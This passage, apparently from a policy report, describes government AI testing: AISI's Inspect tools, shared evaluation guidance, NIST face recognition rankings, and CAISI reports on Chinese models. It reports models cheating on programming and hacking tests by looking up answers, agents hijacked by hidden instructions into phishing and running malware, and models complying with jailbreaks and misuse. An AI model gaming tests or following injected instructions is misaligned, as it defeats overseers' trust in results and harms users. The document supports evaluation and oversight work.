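Researchers might also censor themselves. Someone who hopes for another grant, more computing time or a job at one of these companies may choose a harmless subject without being asked. This would be almost impossible to detect, because the research they avoided would never appear in an application.

The two published studies offer limited reassurance. Anthropic's researchers helped publish a finding suggesting that large models, including Anthropic's, were easier to attack than people had thought, but it applied to the whole industry and didn't identify a flaw in Claude. The 2025 persuasion study was more awkward for OpenAI, since it reported that more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate. But its authors worked for AISI and universities, and OpenAI hadn't yet joined the Alignment Project.

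Refusing company money would remove at least £5.6 million from a field that has few large funders. It would be better to keep the money and limit the companies' influence over how it is spent. AISI could publish each company's contribution and which projects it paid for, and exclude companies from scoring proposals. It could also reserve government money for research that tests the companies' own products, where a conflict of interest would matter most.

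## Inspect: free testing software and shared testing guidance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives grants to a limited number of research teams, but anyone can download its testing software, Inspect. AISI released Inspect as free software in May 2024, arguing that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open software could help universities, companies and governments work together. It now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by the software's creator, JJ Allaire.

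### One small test, step by step

AISI's *Inspect* documentation includes a short test of how well a model gives advice on computer security. The test starts with a dataset, a table that pairs each question with a good answer. One question is how to store passwords securely, and its answer recommends strong hashing algorithms, which scramble a password so that a thief can't easily recover it.

The next part, the solver, gets an answer from the model. Here it prompts the model to act as a security expert and answer each question in a few words. A scorer then marks the replies. Many different wordings could be correct, so it uses a language model to check whether each reply matches the answer in the table.

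Inspect saves the questions, replies and marks in a log, which anyone with the file can open in a viewer. A reader who doubts the overall score can look for questions where the grader was wrong. To test another company's model, the user only has to change the model's name in the command.

In Inspect, the model under test grades its own replies by default. If someone compares two models this way, each has a different grader, and the model that grades more strictly may score lower for that reason alone. Users can avoid this by choosing the same grader for every model.

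The same structure works for more complicated tests. In one example, the solver is an agent that searches a computer for a hidden piece of text, with three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the agent's answer contains the text. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops its code from affecting the tester's machine.

### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence that Inspect is useful comes from organisations that replaced their own software with it, because switching takes much more effort than praising a free tool. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of test questions on its own framework. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new tests in Inspect. Apollo explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it switched partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. According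 to AISI, Apollo said Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, is making the same change. It recommends Inspect for new projects on the page for its older tool, *Vivaria*. It has also built *Hawk*, a platform for running large numbers of Inspect tests on cloud computers, and offers it to others.

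CAISI is the best-documented government user of Inspect apart from AISI. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI says Inspect is the framework it uses to run evaluations. For its 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI used Inspect's standard agent in its hacking and programming tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use Inspect, but don't name them.

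Researchers also use Inspect to study tests themselves. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool built on Inspect that checks multiple-choice tests for flaws, such as badly written questions or shortcuts that let a model guess the answer. The paper also names AstaBench as a set of tests that uses Inspect.

The evidence that the leading developers use Inspect is less direct. AISI's June 2026 announcement about Inspect's use doesn't name any of them. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic built its Petri tool on Inspect, and AISI used Petri for its sabotage tests of Claude. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that other companies would see the results as neutral.

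At least one competitor has built on Petri. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an audit with an internal tool based on Petri's second version. AISI's software therefore seems to have contributed to safety testing at two leading developers, though xAI doesn't mention Inspect and may have changed much of the code.

All these organisations would probably still have tested models without Inspect. Apollo and METR already had working tools, and Anthropic could have built Petri on something else. AISI's contribution was to save them work and give them a common format.

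### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests in areas such as programming, reasoning and general knowledge. AISI started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute. Some of the tests come from AI developers. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, contains 11 Google DeepMind tasks that check whether a model can reason about its own situation. Outsiders can run these tests on any company's model, although their inclusion doesn't show that Google DeepMind uses Inspect.

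The collection has become harder to maintain as it has grown, judging by two changes to its rules. Since May 2026, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories and listed them in a shared register. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the London non-profit that now maintains the project accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report problems and send logs as evidence. Users may need to check tests on the register more carefully, because the maintainers no longer keep all the code.

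In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which explains how it runs tests on a large scale and links to its public code. Besides Inspect, the playbook covers other things a testing team needs, such as running untrusted code safely, recording and paying for calls to commercial models, setting up researchers' computers, and hosting the largest open-weight models. AISI hopes that other organisations will use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". A small university group could use just one part, but few groups could afford the supercomputers described for hosting the largest models.

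### The international network's guidance

Teams that use the same software can still test badly, or in ways that no one can compare, so a network of government institutes has started to write common guidance. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

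In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The San Diego workshops also included researchers and companies. In February 2026, they led to a list of agreed practices and open questions, which the US agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

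The network completed its first full guidance in July, when members met in Seoul. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside testers who run existing tests and mark the results with software. It builds mainly on a NIST draft and repeatedly refers readers to AISI's advice, so much of it is American and British practice endorsed by eight other members.

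Under the guidance, testers should decide why they are running a test, and exactly what it should measure, before they choose one. They should all mark answers the same way, with the same grader. But they don't always have to give every model the same instructions, because finding out the most a model can do may require adapting the instructions to it.

That freedom can inflate scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a tester tries 20 equally good sets of instructions. The best of the 20 scores would average about 59%, just by luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions. As a rule of thumb, testers should use 70–80% of them to improve the instructions and save the rest for the final score, without looking at those beforehand.

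Testers should also keep complete logs, including the grader's, and record the model version and all settings. They should have people check a sample of the automatic marks, and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or noticed the test. They should compare their results with the developer's, because a faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's scores on two public tests.

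Members published separate posts with advice on questions the document leaves open. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these posts. Singapore's institute discusses testing a complete product instead of just the model inside it, while France's advises testers with little money to start by asking which decision their results could change. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

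The guidance is sensible, but it leaves out the kinds of testing that mattered most at Anthropic and OpenAI. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or how likely a model is to misbehave, and it mostly leaves testing of agents to other publications. These kinds of testing are harder to standardise. Members plan to work on agents next. The guidance is also voluntary, like NIST's.

### How a shared tool can change practice

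Nobody has to use Inspect, so it spreads mainly by saving people work. When AISI introduced an extension for hacking tests, it noted that developers had been building their own sandboxes and connections to models for each new test. This left them less time to design the test and made the results hard for others to reproduce. Shorter versions of existing tests save more work. The AISI catalogue includes a programming test with 200 tasks and a 30-task version meant to rank models in the same order.

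Tests that are easy to run can also put pressure on developers. If a university group can run a well-known safety test on a new model within days, a company gains less by leaving the result out of its system card. Customers and journalists can compare the model with its competitors, and the company may decide to fix a weakness before release. This effect is hard to show in any particular case because companies rarely explain why they worked on one weakness rather than another.

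The pressure also depends on comparable results, which shared software doesn't guarantee. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) examines AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 in 20.8% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 27.2% under the published counting method. Another method, which takes account of how well the agent did its intended task, gave 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 ranked first under both methods.

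xAI reported a success rate of 33% for attacks on Grok 4.20 in the same test, but didn't explain how it had counted. A reader therefore can't tell whether Grok did worse than Gemini or about as well.

Full logs would settle many such questions, but people who publish scores often don't publish the logs. Qin and Tong of Wuhan University examined 124 tests from one version of Inspect Evals and tried to reconstruct a past claim based on each. They had to stop in 110 cases because the necessary evidence was missing. The claims may still be right, and anyone could rerun most of the tests. But a new run can't show whether the original result was sound, especially if the model or the grader has changed since.

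CAISI used saved logs to find cheating in its earlier tests. It built a system on Inspect that has several AI models read each transcript and look for cheating. CAISI found several cases in which models had cheated successfully on programming and hacking tests, some by looking up the answers online. It could not have found these cases from the scores alone, because they were scored as successes.

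### Public tests and private ones

Sharing tests freely also makes it more likely that their questions and answers will end up in a model's training text. The model may then remember the answers and score higher than its ability warrants.

Some test authors try to keep the answers out of training data. Inspect Evals encrypts the solutions to Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. The instructions include the password, so the encryption only protects against programs that collect web pages automatically. Keeping a test private is safer, and CAISI does this with its agent hijacking test. But then outsiders can't check the questions or run the test, so governments probably need both public and private tests.

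### Weak scores and release decisions

A developer can run a good test, publish a poor result and release the model anyway. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents that AISI researchers helped to create. The model complied with about 30% of them without any jailbreak. In xAI's Petri-based audit, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when the operator's instructions encouraged this, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI said it would explore further protections, but the model was already publicly available.

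Test results did lead xAI to add a safeguard against another risk. Grok matched or beat human experts on several public tests of biology and chemistry, and xAI says it added filters for dangerous requests in response. The tests came from other researchers, not AISI, and xAI would probably have needed such filters anyway, since its competitors already had them.

Developers also choose which tests to run and on which version of a product. xAI offers Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as a group of agents working together, but published AgentHarm and AgentDojo results only for the single agent. To measure manipulation, xAI used a game in which one AI model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. Grok won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that Grok's persuasiveness posed no significant risk. Unlike AISI's persuasion studies, the game doesn't measure whether a model can change people's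 minds.

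## US public tests of face recognition software

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has tested face recognition software since about 2000. It keeps its test images secret but publishes each company's results. The tests form one of the longest records of a government measuring an AI technology, long enough to show what happens to a technology after a government starts ranking the companies that make it.

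### How the tests work

Face recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person. It can compare a person with a single photograph, such as a traveller with a passport photograph (a one-to-one check), or look for a person in a database (a one-to-many search).

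Face recognition software can make a false match between two different people, or miss a match between two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold, which is the similarity score required for a match, reduces false matches but causes more misses.

Developers anywhere in the world can submit software, and NIST tests it for free. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the agency's tests, Grother (2026) explained that NIST runs each algorithm on images the developer has never seen, without looking inside the algorithm. The programme has no closing date, and NIST lets developers submit when they are ready so that the tests fit their development schedules. They can send a new version to most of the tests every four months. Participants agree to let NIST publish their results. An older article, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, counted 1,014 algorithms from more than 300 developers.

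### The 2019 study

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of whether the software worked equally well for everyone. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

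Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training images matter, since Chinese developers probably have more photographs of East Asians. But Grother and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the differences.

A few companies, including Idemia and NEC, already had one-to-many search algorithms for which Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false match rates between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology, emphasised this result in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It argued that the most accurate software had undetectable differences and that important US government programmes used this software. This was fair about the best products, but most of the algorithms NIST tested did have differences, and a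 buyer could have chosen one of those.

### From a ratio to people

A ratio of false match rates doesn't show how many people are affected. That also depends on who is in the database and whom the operator searches for. Grother gives an example with two groups, in which the software is 100 times more likely to confuse two strangers from group A than two from group B. Nobody in the search is actually in the database, so every match is false:

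| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Chance that two strangers match | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected false matches per search | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| People searched for | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected false matches | 200 | 8 |

The 200 false matches in group A would involve about 181 people (1,000 × [1 − 0.99999^20,000]), because some people would match more than one stranger. In group B, about eight people would have a false match. Group A's false match rate is 100 times group B's, but it would have only 25 times as many false matches because it has a quarter as many people in the database.

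If the operator raised the threshold enough to make both rates 100 times lower, group A would have two false matches and group B would probably have none. The ratio between the rates would be the same, but far fewer people would be at risk of a false accusation. The software would also miss more genuine matches. A company can therefore be right that its false matches are rare even if most of them involve people in one group.

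The example assumes that false matches occur only between people in the same group, and that the software compares each person with every database entry separately. Some one-to-many algorithms work differently, and their false matches hardly increase as the database grows, so operators can't predict their error rates from one-to-one tests.

### What changed after 2019

NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one software data on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that this might have worked in some cases, but said the tests mainly gave developers an incentive to reduce misses overall. They planned to start publishing results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates.

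NIST followed this with a 2022 report on summary measures. It also publishes a table, *FRTE Demographics*, that compares each algorithm's false match rates across 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. NIST last updated the table in March 2025.

Companies soon began to advertise these results. In September 2022 Idemia announced that its one-to-one software had nearly identical false match rates across demographic groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Idemia is the best-documented example of a company with a small gap between demographic groups. However, its success in one-to-many search came before the 2019 study, so the study can't have caused it.

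An announcement by another company, Corsight, shows why such claims need checking. Corsight said in 2022 that its software had equal false match rates for men and women in the Black and white test groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Yet in the same round of results, the false match rate for its worst group was about 20 times the geometric mean for all groups, an average that limits the influence of very high rates. Both statements can be true because they compare different groups.

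Overall accuracy improved more clearly. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 gave them a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. He also shows "broad durable gains" in the software of the American company Rank One Computing between 2017 and 2026. The remaining errors mainly involve very poor photographs, children, injuries and people who have aged a lot between photographs.

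In July 2025 the American company Paravision reported that its new software made 6.9% to 66.6% fewer errors than the previous generation, depending on the test. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that the largest improvement was in searches using photographs taken from the side. NIST then closed the tests until September to install new computers and introduce new sets of images.

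By August 2026 the leading companies had similar scores on the established one-to-one tests and were competing more on difficult photographs, performance in real use and demographic differences (Singal, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). The gaps between companies were also narrowing in one-to-many search (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). But in the September one-to-one results, some tests had new leaders and demographic differences persisted (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

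Those differences can still be very large. Grother said in June 2026 that false match rates varied with demographics for most of the one-to-one algorithms developers submitted. One of his examples, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. The first rate is more than 200 times the second, although newer software may do better.

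### Why companies care about the ranking

Companies use good results as advertising. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many test. According to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*, Rank One also used its results in 2020 to criticise competitors, telling buyers to avoid companies that hadn't submitted one-to-one software for three years or more. If buyers take this advice, a company can't easily escape a poor result by leaving the programme.

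NIST doesn't certify products or choose suppliers. But Grother advises organisations that use face recognition to consult public test results, avoid algorithms whose false match rates vary between groups, and press developers to fix such differences. He also recommends contracts that let buyers replace old software regularly. This gives developers a commercial reason to improve, though there is little public evidence of how often NIST results determine who wins a contract.

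Companies rank higher by improving whatever the ranking measures most prominently. This may be why misses fell across the industry while demographic differences persisted. It is also hard to decide what a fair score would be. An international standard for testing demographic differences has existed since 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics testing for bias standardized while contracts test patience*. But *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure could reliably assess bias. A company can therefore advertise whichever measure makes its product look fairest.

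In October 2026 NIST began requiring a minimum one-to-one accuracy from new participants in its one-to-many test (Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). This gives weaker developers a target, but it will make trends harder to interpret. If the worst newcomers no longer appear in the results, the average score could rise without any company's software improving.

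### Did the tests cause the improvement?

Face recognition became more accurate mainly because developers adopted deep neural networks during the 2010s and trained them on much larger collections of photographs. The same methods transformed other kinds of image recognition, so face recognition would almost certainly have improved without NIST's tests. The tests probably helped, and the public ranking may have sped up the improvement by showing companies how far behind they were and giving buyers a reason to switch.

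NIST's records could provide a better test of its influence. The agency has long compared companies on misses, but it began publishing simple summaries of false match differences only in 2022. Before that, buyers had to find them in long sets of charts. If the summaries influenced developers, the differences should have started to shrink faster after 2022 at companies that were already taking part. Better methods and more data would be unlikely to cause a sudden change in this one type of error just then. Internal company documents would be even stronger evidence if they showed that a poor NIST result had led engineers to collect new training images.

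Some of the measured improvement may come from tuning software for the test. Developers can't train on NIST's hidden images, but they know roughly what kinds of photographs it uses and can submit a new version three times a year. They can also submit prototypes that differ from the products they sell. NIST could check for tuning by running older algorithms on both its old images and the new ones it introduced in 2025. If one company's software did much worse on the new images while its competitors' did not, tuning would be a likely explanation.

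### Performance outside the laboratory

Even a real improvement in the software may not prevent harm in actual use. The 2019 study used no images from surveillance video or the internet. Grother warns that very small, blurred faces can produce high similarity scores for the wrong person, and that error rates rise when someone is looking to the side.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted more false matches in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

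Police investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of possible matches, however low their scores. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person, and a human has to reject them all. Equal false match rates wouldn't help in such a search, because the software always returns a full list.

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful US arrests linked to mistaken face recognition. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. Better software might have avoided the bad match, but officers could also have ruled her out by watching the footage.

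To find out whether better test scores lead to fewer mistakes, researchers would need records from airports, shops and police forces from before and after they changed their software. The records would have to include the number of searches, the false matches and what staff did about them. Comparing these organisations with similar ones that kept their old software would help separate the effect of the new algorithm from the effects of changes in cameras, staff training or the people in the database.

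## American government reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models since 2025, most of them on models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi. Unlike NIST's face recognition tests, which companies choose whether to enter, tests of open-weight models don't require the developer's consent, because CAISI can download the models and run them on its own servers.

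President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish such evaluations. According to NIST's website, the centre is also responsible for assessing "adversary" systems for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the later version R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre used 19 sets of test tasks, some public and others that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

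The best American model beat DeepSeek's most capable model, V3.1, on almost every test. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. Another American model performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost.

DeepSeek's models did much worse than American models on security. In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using leading American models. In these simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

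Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's scores are less one-sided. In December 2025, CAISI published a table that included these results (percentage of tasks solved):

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
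| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

V3.1 was well behind GPT-5 in hacking, but almost level in general knowledge and ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics.

### Later evaluations

The December table came from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released the previous month. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, much like DeepSeek R1-0528, but it agreed with only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

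For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated how many months the model was behind the best American ones. It borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' scores from the test results, using a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds of success (3^2.3). If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

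On this scale V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with models only two months old. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro almost matched Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 90% to its 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI programming test, it scored 44% to Opus's 60%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more convincing than one based on tests the developer selected. But a lag in months is an average over very different skills. AISI, which looked only at hacking, estimated that V4 Pro was four to seven months behind.

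CAISI's conclusion about price had also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this model, also from a Chinese company, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests. But when the requests didn't state a criminal purpose, it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

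Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. Kimi K3 was already available through its developer, Moonshot, which planned to release the model's weights four days after the report. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far a model could turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

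The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had done no better when AISI tested it before its April release, apparently in the same simulation. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

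The institutes called these results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, but separate testing supports the ranking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests that the security company Irregular ran on its own copy of K3. K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, which GLM-5.2 had never done. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which use real software, and the best closed models were still clearly ahead.

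### Do the reports serve American industry?

Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's parent department wants American companies to win customers from Chinese ones, so readers have good reason to ask whether this goal affects the results.

The choice of what to publish is a bigger problem than the language of the reports. CAISI has published little of its work on American models, and the administration has reportedly halted capability reports, which makes further publication unlikely. Readers can therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models but see American models mostly as the standard for comparison.

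Political appointees have also influenced when results appear. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on censorship. The reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 contain no such findings.

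That omission and several of the results CAISI included suggest that it doesn't simply publish whatever makes Chinese models look bad. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, that K2 Thinking had the best score on a mathematics test, and that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The measurements therefore deserve more trust than Lutnick's summary of them.

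The Just Security article argues that there is an imbalance in the opposite direction. Chinese developers publish little about their models' risks compared with American developers. Z.ai, for instance, published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards. AISI's reports also covered only American systems until 2026. More testing of Chinese models would help correct this. But the article also argues for restrictions on those models, and it overstates the evidence in one place. It says CAISI found that each new Chinese model agreed more with the party line, in English as well as Mandarin, but CAISI had described K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English.

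### Comparing unlike systems

A second criticism is that CAISI tests Chinese and American models under different conditions. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI said it turned off the filters around the American models when measuring ability, but tested safeguards on the public versions, with filters on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding filters.

CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters because that is how a customer who runs one on their own servers would get it. The test makes sense for such a customer, but it is less informative for someone who uses a model through DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own service. Those services may have extra protections, and CAISI warned that its results might not apply to them. The comparison also can't show that American companies train their models to be safer, because the American models were tested with filters.

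CAISI could answer this by also running the safeguard tests on American models without their filters. It could also compare Chinese models with gpt-oss, which customers can download too. The 2025 summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the American models' response to jailbreaks.

The set-up can change the results considerably. Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, audited K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter, and on another host without the filter and with extended reasoning turned off. The results differed enough that Agarwal thought single scores were too unstable to base policy on.

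The difference in set-up can also make a Chinese model look less dangerous than it is. K3 was worse at hacking than American models with their filters off, but the public can't use those unfiltered versions, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

### Why open weights make findings harder to use

OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent protected every user at once. Moonshot can do that only for people who use K3 through its own service. It can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so those users can benefit from a government finding only through the next version.

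Even good safeguards offer limited protection in a downloaded model, because people who run their own copy can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse such a model.

A finding is most useful before the weights are released, while the developer can still retrain the model or keep it private. The report on K3 came four days before the planned release, too late for much retraining of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Governments would need access much earlier to influence the decision to release a model's weights, but CAISI has announced no testing agreement with a Chinese developer.

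Once a model's weights are public, its users are best placed to act on a report. A business that reads about hijacking can choose another model, add its own filters, or keep the agent away from passwords and customer records. The Just Security author hopes that cloud companies and large buyers will adopt testing standards first, and that government contracts will later require them. Public rankings put similar pressure on makers of face recognition software.

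It is unclear whether CAISI's reports have changed which models users choose. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but this rise came before the first large report. CAISI could publish download figures from before and after each report, and compare them with figures for models it hadn't criticised.

Attackers can also use the published reports to learn which free model is best at hacking and least likely to refuse. The added risk is probably small, because an attacker could discover the same thing by trying a few models, and CAISI publishes scores rather than instructions.

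Open weights let anyone with enough computing power repeat a test on exactly the same model, even years later, so readers don't have to take the word of CAISI or the developer.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot AI changed a model's training to make it less capable of hacking. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the new model as a version of K3 with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

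Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the data left in exploited 90.5% of them within three attempts, and the released version exploited 81.0%. K3 had exploited 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training would have added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the data prevented only 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

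The effect was probably small because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The model also retained whatever K3 had already learned.

Still, the removal may have made some difference to what criminals can download. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower, but would have beaten it without the removal. The change also stays with the model when someone downloads it, whereas a filter on Moonshot's servers would not. Someone with enough data and computing power could teach the model the missing material again, but that takes more work than asking it for help.

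Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier connects the decision with the findings of AISI or CAISI, which had reported on K3's hacking ability three months earlier. That timing is not evidence that the institutes influenced Moonshot.

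Moonshot had its own reasons to act, since its internal tests had shown the ability growing. Governments may also have put pressure on it in other ways. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before the release, though Moonshot must already have done most of the training.

AISI and CAISI could test K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and compare its score with K3's 32%. That would show how much more dangerous the new model is, but not how much removing the hacking data helped. To measure that, they would need the version trained on the hacking data, and Moonshot has not offered that version for download.

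## Agents that broke test rules in 2026, and British advice to developers

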